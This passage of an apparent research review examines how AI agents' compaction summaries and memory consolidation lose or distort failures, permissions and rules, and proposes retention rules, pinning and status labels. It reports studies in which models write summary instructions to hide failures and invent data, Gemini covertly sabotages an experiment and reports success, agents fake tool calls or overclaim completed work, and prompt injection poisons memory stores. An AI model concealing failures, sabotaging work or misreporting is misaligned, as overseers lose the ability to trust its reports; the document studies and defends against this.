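| gpt-oss-20b | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The tasks may have offered more opportunities for one error than for the other, so this is not a paired test. The percentages are also minimums, because two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 read only the summaries that a program had flagged, and Chu doesn't know how many the program missed.

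The false permissions were rare, but they affected what agents did. In the clearest cases, someone had approved an action and later withdrawn the approval, and the summary left out the withdrawal. In two sets of runs that continued from summaries with false permissions, agents acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral text, the number fell to 7. With the full history, it was zero. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

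### Direct evidence of hidden misconduct

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's training runs. According to Chu, OpenAI reported compaction summaries in which a model wrote instructions to hide failures and to invent missing data without saying so. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's, and said better grading reduced the rate in later runs. These figures come from training, so they may not apply to released models.

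A simple retention count would misjudge these summaries, because an instruction to hide a failed test has to mention the failed test, and a judge would therefore mark the failure as kept. The paired test needs a separate mark for any text that tells the next instance what to disclose. Some scaffolds are set up to weaken instructions in summaries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* notes that Hermes Agent, which Lee and colleagues used, tells the model to treat each summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". It is unclear whether this would stop an agent from following an instruction to conceal something.

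Chu also cites a red-teaming study by Remedios and colleagues (2026), in which a coding agent could fabricate facts in its compaction summaries because nobody monitored them. The agent had instructions to attack, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would do this unprompted.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's input with zeros, so the training job ran normally but did nothing. In its reasoning before the status update, it considered whether to mention the zeros and decided against it, because "the instructions are to provide a summary of the operations". It then reported a successful run with no operational errors. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked directly whether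 the summary left out any local changes.

Gemini covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the ten other models made none in 200. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The status update also went to people, so it resembles a final report more than a compaction summary.

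Agents can also try to falsify the raw log. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat an automated scorer. The evaluation organisation METR, cited by Smyth and colleagues, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A test of summaries should therefore use a log that the scaffold writes and the agent can't edit.

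Developers also describe misreporting in their system cards, the safety documents published with new models. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's cards, which include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 may pass on claims from subagents without checking them. The quoted passages concern what agents tell users or pass on to them.

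These sources provide evidence that, during training, some models wrote summaries that included instructions to conceal failures. None of the sources documents a deployed agent hiding its own violation by leaving it out of a compaction summary, or compares how often such summaries keep favourable and unfavourable events.

### Telling the explanations apart

An agent can misreport its errors for several reasons, and each one predicts a different result when a tester changes the setup.

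| Explanation | What the tester changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to be brief | Allow a much longer summary | Favourable and unfavourable events return at similar rates |
| A prompt that asks only for progress | Ask for failures, causes and checks that never ran | The gap closes |
| Lenient judgment of its own work | Present the same log in a new context as another agent's work | The gap shrinks |
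| Training that rewards apparent success | Compare versions of the model before and after such training | The gap is wider after training |
| Concealment | Tell the model that an overseer will, or will not, read the text | Failures disappear mainly from what the overseer reads |

Brevity can explain many omissions in summaries, but it doesn't explain the false claims in final reports, since "I reviewed every file" is hardly shorter than "I reviewed 30 of 50 files".

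The wording of the prompt is a plausible cause of misreporting in compaction, since several default prompts ask for progress and next steps but don't mention failures. It explains less in the overclaiming study, where the prompt asked about the scope of the review. Chu found that replacing the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the system prompt with a more precise one reduced the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 1.8 to 0.3 percent in new tasks, so a hidden motive isn't needed to explain that error.

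Prompts can also pressure agents to complete the task. When Peng and colleagues told agents that a justified stop would count as completing the task, GPT-6-astra took the right route after a failed check in 79 percent of cases, up from 23 percent. However, it also stopped more often when it should have continued. Twelve of the 13 agents stayed below 50 percent, so the prompt was not the only cause. The experiment measured what the agents did, not how they reported it.

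An agent may also overrate its own work without meaning to deceive. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions and pieces of code, and changed only where the work appeared in the conversation. Models tended to rate the same work as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it. In one test, a randomly chosen correct piece of code outscored an incorrect one about 99 percent of the time when the code came from the user, but 92 percent of the time when it came from the model's previous turn. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently help.

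Compaction usually puts the summary request at the end of a history full of the model's own turns, which is close to the arrangement that produced the bias in Khullar and colleagues' study. They tested ratings, not summaries, so the effect on compaction is a guess. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so a tester who wants to compare how a model reports its own work and another agent's has to move the events out of the model's own turns, not just change the name attached to them.

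The explanation that best fits the final reports is that training rewarded apparent success. If graders can't see whether an agent read every file, they may prefer a confident report to one that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues propose this explanation but didn't test it. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. A model could then have learned to claim completion without learning that the claim must be true.

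Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI accepted the first of these explanations for its earlier o3 model, attributing the model's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change but still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

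An agent can only conceal an error it knows about, and often it may not know. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents had usually seen the rule, and in a judged sample of violations of document rules, they had written it down beforehand in 89 percent of cases. But 37 of the 178 judged violations happened as a test or by mistake, and in a fifth of them the agent assumed that the tool would block a forbidden action. Some false claims of compliance could therefore be sincere. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and an agent that has forgotten a rule can't report breaking it. In 174 cases in DMAIC-Bench, agents logged the failing check before doing the forbidden analysis and handed in the log with the report, which an agent trying to hide the failure would be unlikely to do.

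To test what the agent knew, the tester can copy the history just before compaction and ask the agent, working from that copy, to list every failure and broken rule. If it lists the failed reset but leaves it out of the summary, it left the reset out despite knowing about it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a similar idea used in training. After its main answer, the model writes a separate confession, which OpenAI rewards only for honesty. Models often confess to behaviour that they hid in the answer. OpenAI says that when a confession fails, it is usually because the model is confused.

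A model may leave a failure out of its summary but report it truthfully when asked directly in a copy of the session. This doesn't prove concealment, because the summary prompt may never have asked about failures. The tester can rule that out by adding the same question to the summary prompt. If the model still omits the failure, neither ignorance nor the prompt explains the omission. Changing who will read the summary can then help separate concealment from a trained habit, although training may also have taught the model to conceal.

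Operators can run most of these tests themselves, since they control the prompt and the summary length and decide what to tell the model about its readers. Usually only developers have versions of a model from before and after a particular stage of training.

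## Reviewing memory that is merged between sessions

An error in a compaction summary affects the rest of one session, but it can affect every later session if the agent also saves it in its stored memory. Claude Code, for example, starts each session by loading its own notes, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, according to Anthropic.

Memory consolidation reworks an agent's notes between sessions. Unlike in compaction, much of the input is already summarised, so details that the agent left out of a note may not be recoverable. Consolidation can also overwrite or delete the notes it merges, whereas compaction can leave the raw log intact.

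The idea goes back at least to *Generative Agents* (2023), in which a model turned the stored observations of simulated characters into general "reflections". In 2025, the agent framework Letta introduced "sleep-time compute", which lets an agent rewrite its stored context between sessions.

### One pass, step by step

Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a consolidation feature for the company's Managed Agents service, still in research preview in November 2026. Agents on this service save notes in a memory store, a collection of up to 2,000 text files. One pass, called a dream, works as follows:

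1. A developer starts the dream with an API request that names a memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, and the model that will do the work. The developer can add instructions.
2. The service copies the store, and the model reads the notes together with the transcripts of the chosen sessions.
3. The model writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it found across sessions. This usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours.
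4. The developer reviews the new store and either attaches it to future sessions or discards it. The dream never changes the original store.

Because the model reads transcripts as well as notes, it can check a note against what happened in the session it came from, unless the developer left that session off the list.

Replacing contradicted entries with the latest value works well for facts that change, such as a user's preferred date format, but badly when the later entry is a guess. Suppose an agent notes that a failed reset emptied several tables, then writes in a later session that "some database tables are empty by design". The later note would replace the earlier one unless the model rejected it based on the transcripts.

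The sample instruction in Anthropic's documentation reads "Focus on coding-style preferences; ignore one-off debugging notes." A note about a failed database reset could easily count as a one-off debugging note, so a developer who copies the example may lose the note.

According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a note creates a version that nobody can edit and that remains after someone deletes the note. The service keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. Developers can export versions, and can restore an old one by writing its text back into the store.

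The same page suggests switching sessions to the new store after a dream and then archiving or deleting the old one. The choice matters for an audit because archiving makes the old store read-only, while deleting it permanently removes all its notes and versions.

### How other systems differ

OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a set of developer notes in the Codex source code, describes a background process that starts automatically when a user opens a new session. A model first extracts notes from recent sessions that have been idle for long enough. Codex then selects some of these notes, and a separate agent merges them into shared files.

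When selecting notes, Codex ignores those that no session has used for a set number of days and ranks the rest mainly by how often sessions have used them. If no task needs a damaged database for a few months, Codex could drop the warning about the damage just before a task needs the database again.

After each successful pass, Codex resets the version history it uses to detect changes. It first removes the file that lists those changes, so deleted text doesn't remain there. This helps a user who wants text deleted, but an investigator can't compare the new files with the old ones unless someone made a copy. The notes from individual sessions are in a separate database, which may still hold text that the merged files no longer contain.

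OpenAI's user guide, also titled *Memories*, says the feature is off by default. It advises teams to put required rules in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, or in other documentation stored with the code.

In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) implemented a third design, an agent that rewrites its memory every simulated night. The model gives each item an importance score from 1 to 5. When the memory exceeds its size limit, a program deletes details from the least important items first, until only their one-line summaries remain. If the note about the reset had a low score, the program could cut it to "database reset failed", without the cause or the affected tables.

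| | Anthropic's dreams | Codex | Zou's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Request from a developer | Start of a session | End of each simulated day |
| Input | Memory store and 1 to 100 transcripts | Notes from selected sessions and a list of changes | Current memory and the day's transcript |
| Contradictions | Latest value wins | No fixed rule described | No fixed rule described |
| Removal | Duplicates and outdated entries, in the new store only | Unused and low-ranked session notes | Details of the least important items |
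| Earlier versions | Original store unchanged; version history for each note | Reset after each successful pass | Not described |

### One error through three passes

A record can disappear even when each change looks reasonable, as the following invented example shows. At the end of the invoice session on 3 March, the agent saves an accurate note about the failed reset.

In the first pass, the model finds two other notes about permission errors and merges all three into a general lesson. In the second, it combines that lesson with a note that the user asked for quick tests, and records a preference for tests that don't use the database. By the third pass, the user has asked for the full test suite before every release. That request contradicts the recorded preference, so the model deletes the preference.

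| Stage | Text of the note | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "3 March, invoice export: reset_db.sh stopped with a permission error. Tables customers and credit_notes are empty. Not repaired." | The raw log, for the exact command and error message |
| After pass 1 | "Database resets can fail because of permissions. Check access first." | The date, the affected tables, and whether anyone repaired them |
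| After pass 2 | "The user prefers tests that don't use the database." | The user's exact words and the notes that the model merged |
| After pass 3 | No note | Evidence that the note existed, which pass removed it, and which sessions read each version |

After the second pass, the note may also lead the agent to skip database tests in every project that shares this memory. After the third, it may lead the agent to run the same reset again.

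A reviewer who compares only the second and third versions will see the model correctly remove an outdated preference. The reviewer can see the problem only by comparing against the original note.

### What repeated consolidation does to notes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether lessons that a model writes from past work help it later. In one test, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 visual puzzles without any memory. It then updated its memory after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds through the same puzzles, it solved only about 53 percent. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19.

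The fall from 100 to 53 percent probably overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail the next time. Ten repeated runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles give a fairer comparison. Average accuracy still fell substantially, from 58.5 percent without memory to 55.1 percent after one round of consolidation and 38.5 percent after ten.

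Coding agents with full control over their own memory showed a similar decline. GPT-5.5 solved 78 percent of puzzles without memory and reached 80 percent with it, but had fallen to 68 percent by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 28 percent without memory, reached 40 percent with it, and then fell to 18 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58 percent to 48 percent, which was still better than its 40 percent without memory.

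One cause is that models drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, as in the first pass of the invented example. Zhang and colleagues had agents work through 15 tasks in a simulated science laboratory. When one memory covered all the tasks so far, overgeneralised notes built up about five times as fast as when the model wrote a fresh memory for each task. A language model judged which notes were too general.

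A single bad note can lower an agent's success rate. In a simulated web shop, the rate rose when the researchers deleted one stored procedure, which had kept the agent clicking through to the next page instead of buying the product.

To find out which part of consolidation causes the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes:

| Permitted update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
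|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| No consolidation, raw records only | 76.6% |

In the table, forbidding both rewriting and deletion gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes gained another 20. These results only partly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. The model apparently builds on its old mistakes even when it can't edit them.

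The agent's accuracy was 14 points higher when it could delete notes than when it could only add them. But an investigator may need a note that hinders the agent. An operator can meet both needs by removing notes from the agent's memory and keeping a copy elsewhere.

These scores measure how well agents solve tasks, so they don't show how often notes about failures survive. Zou's experiment comes closer because it tests recall of particular facts. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long, and rewrote its memory every night. It then answered 84 questions about what users had said. Across three such histories, it averaged 76 percent correct, compared with 14 percent when the memory held only the most recent messages that fit.

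Recall was no worse for older facts than for recent ones, so repeated rewriting doesn't always degrade a memory. The size limit in this experiment grew every night and never forced out a whole item, which may explain part of the difference from the puzzle results. Zou also tested only one model.

The same model was much worse at rejecting plausible errors. Before each nightly rewrite, Zou corrupted 40 percent of the messages, mostly by changing or inventing details, and recall fell to 60 percent. The agent often stored a wrong detail even when another message contained the right one. In such cases it answered 40 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 75 percent without corruption.

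Inserting passages from *Moby-Dick* into the same share of messages had no effect on average recall. In the one run Zou examined, the memory contained no text from the novel, but it did contain 112 notes marking content as corrupted. A model can therefore filter out text that is obviously out of place, but it may well keep a believable claim such as "some database tables are empty by design".

### When a summary outlasts its source

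Deleting a record doesn't delete the summaries that a model has already made from it. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a 2026 study published by the software company Workday, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much remains after deletion. They planted invented secrets, such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in 500 chat histories. The agent's memory stored the user's original messages, a list of key facts, or one sentence per session. Testers then tried to make the agent repeat the secrets.

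Summarising removed many of the secrets. When memory held the original messages, testers extracted 73 percent of the secrets from Gemma 3 12B and 70 percent from GPT-4o-mini. When it held key facts instead, they extracted 29 and 28 percent. The share of ordinary questions about the user answered correctly fell by only about 5 percentage points. One-sentence summaries reduced extraction to 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini but made little further difference for Gemma.

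In a smaller test with 50 histories, the researchers deleted the secrets in several ways. The table shows how often testers could still recover a secret from a memory that stored key facts.

| Deletion | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% |
| Original message only | 21% | 22% |
| Original message and summary | 0% | 0% |

Most of the secrets were already unrecoverable before any deletion, so the 21 percent doesn't mean that deleting the original message worked in the other 79 percent of cases. Where a secret had reached the summary, deleting the original message made practically no difference. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, removing the secret from the summary, and replacing the secret with a redaction mark each brought recovery to zero.

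With only 50 histories, the true rate could be as high as 6 percent even when the test found zero cases. The secrets were random strings, which testers can find with an exact search. This test would miss a fact, such as a user's illness, that survives in different words. Both models are small or old by late 2026 standards, but the basic problem doesn't depend on the model, since deleting one text leaves its copies in place.

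Deleting information completely therefore requires removing it from every derived copy. In Anthropic's service, a developer has to change or delete the current note before redacting its earlier versions, which removes their text but keeps the record of who changed what and when. The developer also has to check any store that a dream produced from the old one. In Codex, when no session notes remain selected, the software clears the collected notes but leaves merged files such as MEMORY.md for the consolidation agent to update.

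For an investigator, a note that outlasts its transcript is a problem because nobody can check it any more.

### Instructions from untrusted text

A prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction when it was only supposed to read it. Anthropic's memory guide warns that if an agent reads untrusted material, such as web pages or output from other companies' tools, a prompt injection could put malicious content into the memory store. The guide says later sessions would then read that content as trusted memory.

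If the model consolidates such a note with notes from the user's own sessions and omits its source, a reviewer may mistake it for something the user requested.

Anthropic gives sessions write access to a memory store by default but recommends read-only access for any store that the agent doesn't need to change. Codex has a setting that excludes sessions from memory if they used web search or certain outside tools. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, advises that notes should record what happened and never include instructions for how the agent should behave. The second pass in the invented example would break that rule, because it turns an event into a preference.

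### Reviewing a pass

A reviewer can check a consolidation pass before any session uses the result:

1. **Compare versions.** List every note that the pass added, changed, merged or removed. With Anthropic's dreams, the two stores are available side by side. With Codex, the operator has to copy the memory folder regularly, since consolidation starts automatically and resets its history. Every few passes, compare the current notes with the oldest saved version as well, to catch changes that look harmless one at a time.

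2. **Trace each note to its source session.** Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that the audit log shows which agent and session a note came from. For a merged note, this may be the session that ran the dream. The transcript of that session remains available, so the reviewer can see what the model read before it wrote the note. It is easier to ask in the dream's instructions that every note keep its date and the identifiers of its source sessions. A note without a source should not go into the new store as an established fact, and a stated preference needs a message in which the user expressed it.

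3. **Sample the deletions.** Read every removed note that mentions a failure, a prohibition or an unfinished repair, and take a random sample of the rest. For each one, check whether its content survives in another note and, if not, whether a later session needs it. If 60 randomly chosen deletions contain no mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 5 percent. The sample should include details that the model cut from surviving notes, because the date and the table names in the example disappeared in a rewrite, two passes before the model deleted the note.

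## Writing an explicit rule for what summaries keep

An operator can write an explicit retention rule to replace whatever rule the scaffold happens to follow. The rule lists the kinds of content in an agent's history and specifies how to handle each. It also has to name the part of the system that handles each kind, because a model often doesn't follow the rule when it is only asked to.

### An example on one page

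The rule below is for the invoice agent and uses four treatments. Text kept word for word goes back into the context after every compaction. When the model summarises an item, it chooses the words but must include the facts the rule lists. A pointer is a short line with the number of a raw log entry, which the agent can open for details. Dropped content remains only in the log. The example adds log numbers and a few events to the session.

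| Content | Treatment | What the agent reads after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| User's constraints | Word for word | User, log 212: "Don't change anything in the billing folder. Another team owns it." |
| Permissions granted and revoked | Word for word, with the grant and its withdrawal together | User, log 240: "You can reset the test database." User, log 263: "No more resets, please." |
| Unresolved failures and their causes | Summarised, with command, exit code, cause and present state | reset_db.sh stopped with exit code 1 because the account may not delete tables. Tables customers and credit_notes are empty. Not repaired. Log 251. |
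| Resolved failures | Pointer | Two import errors, both fixed: log 97 and 130. |
| Irreversible actions | Word for word | Email sent to the billing team, log 288: "Please check the rounding in rates.py." |
| Violations | Summarised, with the instruction, the action and whether the user knows | Edited billing/rates.py (log 341) despite the ban (log 212). Undone (log 344). User not yet told. |
| Results | Summarised, with exact numbers and a status label | Checked: 14 export tests ran and passed. Not run: the other 216. Log 298. |
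| Routine output, such as file listings | Dropped | Nothing |

Five further clauses settle cases that the table leaves open:

1. The scaffold stores the word-for-word text and puts it back. The summarising model never rewrites it.
2. Only the user or the operator can cancel a constraint or restore a permission.
3. An item that fits two rows gets the treatment that preserves more. The failed reset also destroyed data, so its exact command stays.
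4. Word-for-word text may fill up to 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, the agent pauses and asks the user which entries still apply.
5. The raw log lasts at least as long as any text that points to it.

Summaries should keep the exact wording of constraints because a paraphrase can lose an important condition. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026), two people checked 100 compaction results that a program had already scored. They judged that the rule had been weakened in 28 percent of the cases the program had counted as preserved, mostly where strong compression had removed a qualifier.

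Losing a withdrawal of permission can lead the agent to take an action the user has forbidden, as in the cases Chu described, while losing a permission usually means only that the user has to answer one extra question. The rule therefore keeps the withdrawal even after it has cancelled the permission, since the summary may still mention the old permission elsewhere.

The agent can finish the task without the row on violations, but it can't write an accurate final report without it.

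### Asking in the prompt

The easiest way to apply the rule is to paste it into the summary prompt. This helps but isn't enough, because the agents that Salle and colleagues tested dropped rules even when asked to keep them.

*Lost in Context Compaction* tests Anthropic's default prompt with an added instruction to preserve every constraint that should govern later replies, including its conditions and details. In the chat histories, the addition raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3. Compliance rose by 11 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

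Zerhoudi and colleagues tested repeated compaction with a prompt that asked the model to keep safety rules. They took 20 instruction files that developers had written for coding agents and published on GitHub. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shortened each file by half, five times in a row, using the prompt behind Claude Code's /compact command. After one round, 53 percent of the safety rules remained, and after five, 10 percent remained.

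Five halvings leave about 3 percent of the original text, far less than most sessions would keep of their instructions. The researchers also cut every output to its token budget before scoring it, so a rule at the end of an overlong summary counted as lost. Claude Code rereads its main instruction file from disk after a compaction, so a file of this kind wouldn't normally go through this process. For the first round, the paper's results table gives survival rates of 45 to 53 percent for the four language models, but its limitations section gives 19 to 42 percent.

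The first-round result is still informative because Sonnet kept 53 percent of the rules despite the request, about the same share as a model would keep if it halved a file without regard to its content.

### Collecting instructions outside the summary

A scaffold can avoid the problem by storing the user's instructions before any summariser processes them. When there are few user messages, it can keep them all. CONPACT's tool-use histories contained nine user messages per 100,000 tokens on average, and its research histories contained one. Keeping every message in order also preserves any withdrawals of earlier instructions, and it doesn't rely on a model to identify which messages contain rules.

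This gets expensive when users paste long documents or talk to the agent for hours. The chat histories in CONPACT averaged 257 user messages. For such cases, the researchers built an extractor, a small model that picks out constraints as the user gives them:

1. After each user message, Qwen3.5-9B reads the message, the assistant's previous reply and the list of constraints so far. The reply helps it interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the list helps it avoid duplicates.
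2. The model records an instruction only if it would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later. Its prompt tells it to discard uncertain cases and instructions that concern only the current task.
3. For each new constraint, the model writes a one-sentence version and quotes the words that support it.
4. After every compaction, the scaffold adds the list to the end of the summary.

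The table compares this with six ordinary compaction methods, averaged, on the 15 handwritten constraints. All figures are percentages.

| | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the compacted text | 11.6 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Constraints in the extractor's list | 93.7 | 95.1 | 90.3 |
| Compliance with the compacted text alone | 54.4 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Compliance with the list added | 96.2 | 96.3 | 93.4 |
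| Compliance with the constraint restated | 98.4 | 96.0 | 94.4 |

The extractor needed at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens, because it reads little besides the user's messages.

These results probably overstate how well it works. In this test, every constraint began with "For the rest of this session", and the extractor's prompt tells the model to look for that kind of lasting instruction. Users often leave that phrase out. The extractor could mistake "Don't change anything in the billing folder" for an instruction about the current task and skip it. For a coding agent, the operator should therefore change the second step so that the model records anything that still applies to the next step of the same task.

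Even with the helpful wording, the extractor missed about one in eight constraints on actions, which include bans and approval requirements. The published figures don't show how often the extractor records a rule the user never gave.

The other main problem is outdated rules, because the extractor can add rules to its list but has no step for removing them. Suppose the user later writes, "The billing team has agreed, go ahead and fix it there." The extractor may treat this as an instruction for the current task and ignore it, so the old ban stays in the list. A better version would mark the ban as replaced and store the user's message beside it. It should never cancel a rule without such a message, because an outdated ban at least makes the agent ask the user, while a wrong cancellation is harder to notice.

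### Pinning the text

An extractor finds instructions, and pinning keeps compaction from removing them. In Chen's version, the scaffold also checks after every compaction that the pinned rules are still in the context. Violations fell from 30 percent after ordinary compaction to zero on all seven models.

The pinned policy took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5 percent of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. Chen also tested requests that the policies allowed, such as an email to a colleague inside the company or a purchase under the spending limit. Agents completed 99 percent of these with pinning, compared with 90 percent when the policy was in the full history.

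Each scenario had a short, explicit policy, so the experiment shows that putting a rule back works but doesn't show that a scaffold can find the rule. Chen notes that pinning can't protect a rule unless someone has stated it in words the scaffold can quote. It can also fail when later text falsely claims the operator's authority.

Pinned text grows slowly in most sessions. The coding sessions from SWE-chat had about six constraints each, or roughly 280 tokens at 47 tokens per rule. Reaching the example's limit of 10,000 tokens would take more than 200 rules. In one of Chen's tests, agents still followed the relevant policy when the scaffold had pinned it among 15 unrelated ones. They might follow it less reliably in a list of hundreds, and the operator pays for the extra tokens with every model call.

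An agent can also ignore a rule that it has just read. In the inbox experiment, deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions when the instruction was repeated after compaction. The operator should therefore also enforce a rule outside the model when a program can check it. If the agent's account can't write to the billing folder, a lost instruction can't lead to an edit there. The instruction should still stay pinned, because an agent that meets an unexplained permission error may look for a way around it.

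### Sorting text by type

Pinning every line would defeat the purpose of compaction, so a scaffold needs a way to choose which lines to pin. Zerhoudi and colleagues sort each line of an agent's stored knowledge into one of five types. Their program, TypeCompact, keeps constraints and step-by-step procedures unchanged, shortens factual statements and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders or drops them. It then checks that every constraint remains and restores any that are missing.

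The shortest safe output is as long as all the constraints and procedures together:

B_min = total length of constraints + total length of procedures

In the researchers' sample of agent files, these two types made up 41 percent of the items. If the items were equally long, TypeCompact could cut a typical file to half its length without changing a rule, but not to a quarter. The results fit this estimate. The table gives the percentage of constraints that remained after one compaction of the 20 files.

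| Method | Cut to 50% | Cut to 25% | Cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, /compact prompt | 53 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48 | 29 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45 | 26 | 17 |
| MaRS-FL, which selects items by a single overall score | 99 | 75 | 43 |
| TypeCompact | 100 | 95 | 80 |

TypeCompact's lead comes partly from how the test was scored. The researchers counted only constraints that their classifier recognised, and TypeCompact pins whatever the classifier recognises, so losing a rule that the classifier missed doesn't lower its score. MaRS-FL pins nothing and still kept 99 percent of the counted constraints at half length, which suggests that selecting whole items prevents much of the loss when compression is mild.

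The paper also reports that TypeCompact kept 96 percent of constraints over five rounds of halving. This is hard to reconcile with the 80 percent it kept in a single cut to a tenth, since five halvings should shrink the text even further.

In a test with 200 medical scenarios, agents took the correct action 97 percent of the time after TypeCompact and 92.5 percent after a summary by Sonnet 4.6. But they did so 98 percent of the time when the scaffold kept the first part of the policy and cut the rest. TypeCompact's behavioural advantage over a simple method is therefore less certain than one would expect from the retention figures.

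The classifier's mistakes matter most when a user states a rule as a fact. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms. GPT-5.4-mini recognised all the commands but only 62 percent of the plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". A program that searched for words like "never" recognised none of the statements. The model recognised 90 percent of them when it instead judged whether some action could become unsafe if the line disappeared, though it then missed a few of the commands. An extractor that looks for commands could easily miss a rule like "The billing team owns that folder".

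The five types also fit an agent's record of its own actions poorly. A failed database reset counts as a past event, which the scheme allows a scaffold to discard. The scheme also has no separate type for permissions, violations or irreversible actions. An operator who adopts it for session histories should add the missing rows from the example rule and set separate rules for handling them.

When the pinned text doesn't fit, TypeCompact marks its output as unsafe so the scaffold can stop or split the material. This may be the most useful part of the design. In files where the rules nearly filled the budget, TypeCompact marked the output as unsafe in 28 percent of cases. Without the final check, the program reported that every constraint had survived when it had dropped 57 percent of them on average. The fourth clause of the example rule serves the same purpose by making the agent pause.

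### Removing whole items

*Beyond Compaction* proposes structured eviction as an alternative to having a model summarise the history. The scaffold follows a rule to remove complete units of history, such as the output of an old command or all the messages of a finished subtask, and leaves the rest unchanged.

What the agent loses depends on how the scaffold chooses which parts of the history to drop. Chen compared several ways of shortening the same histories, in which the first turn contained a policy. Agents broke the policy in 38 percent of runs when the scaffold kept only the newest messages, in 26 percent when a model wrote a summary, and in none when the scaffold kept the oldest turn as well as the newest ones. The last method worked because it kept the turn containing the policy. An eviction rule should therefore depend on the kind of content as well as its age.

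Tool output is the obvious first thing to remove. Salle and colleagues cite a study by Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) in which replacing a coding agent's old tool output with placeholders cost less than having a model summarise the history, and the agent solved as many tasks. Under the example rule, the scaffold would remove a test run's output only after writing a line with the command, exit code, counts and log number.

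Once eviction has left only messages that must stay, the scaffold has to summarise some of them, move them to a file or stop. For this reason, the method that cleared old tool output in Salle and colleagues' tests also used ordinary summaries.

### Labelling results

A status label prevents a summary from presenting unfinished or unchecked work as done. The label has to record both how the command ended and whether anything confirmed the result afterwards.

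| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | The command ended normally and a separate step confirmed the result | export.py corrected, and the 14 export tests pass |
| Unchecked | The command ended normally, but nothing confirmed the result | New totals saved for 40 invoices, file not opened |
| Failed | The command returned an error | reset_db.sh, exit code 1 |
| Interrupted | Something stopped the command before it finished | Totals printed for 40 invoices, exit code 143, nothing saved |
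| Not run | The agent skipped or postponed the step | 216 tests that need the database |

The scaffold runs the commands, so it can record exit codes and timeouts without calling a model. An exit code of 0 doesn't show that the work is correct, so the scaffold should write "unchecked" until the log contains a test result or an opened file that confirms it. To record "not run", it needs a list of the steps the agent was supposed to take. For example, it has to get the total of 230 tests from the test program or the project's files.

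The rule should let a summariser copy a label such as "unchecked", but change it to "checked" only when a new entry in the log supports the change. Otherwise the second summary could drop a doubt that the first one recorded, and the agent would have no reason to check.

For the killed Python script, an "interrupted" label would have indicated to the next session that the two printed results might not be in the output file. No published experiment appears to have measured how often such labels prevent this kind of error. But they add only a few words per result, and a reviewer can check them against the log.

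### Why task scores can't settle what to keep

Developers usually choose a compaction method by running the agent on a benchmark and comparing scores. Salle and colleagues compared five methods this way, with compaction at 160,000 tokens. The baseline was self-summarising, in which the working model writes the summary. Each of the other four methods changed one thing about the baseline. The table shows the results on PaperBench, where a score of 1 means a complete replication.

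| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarising | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
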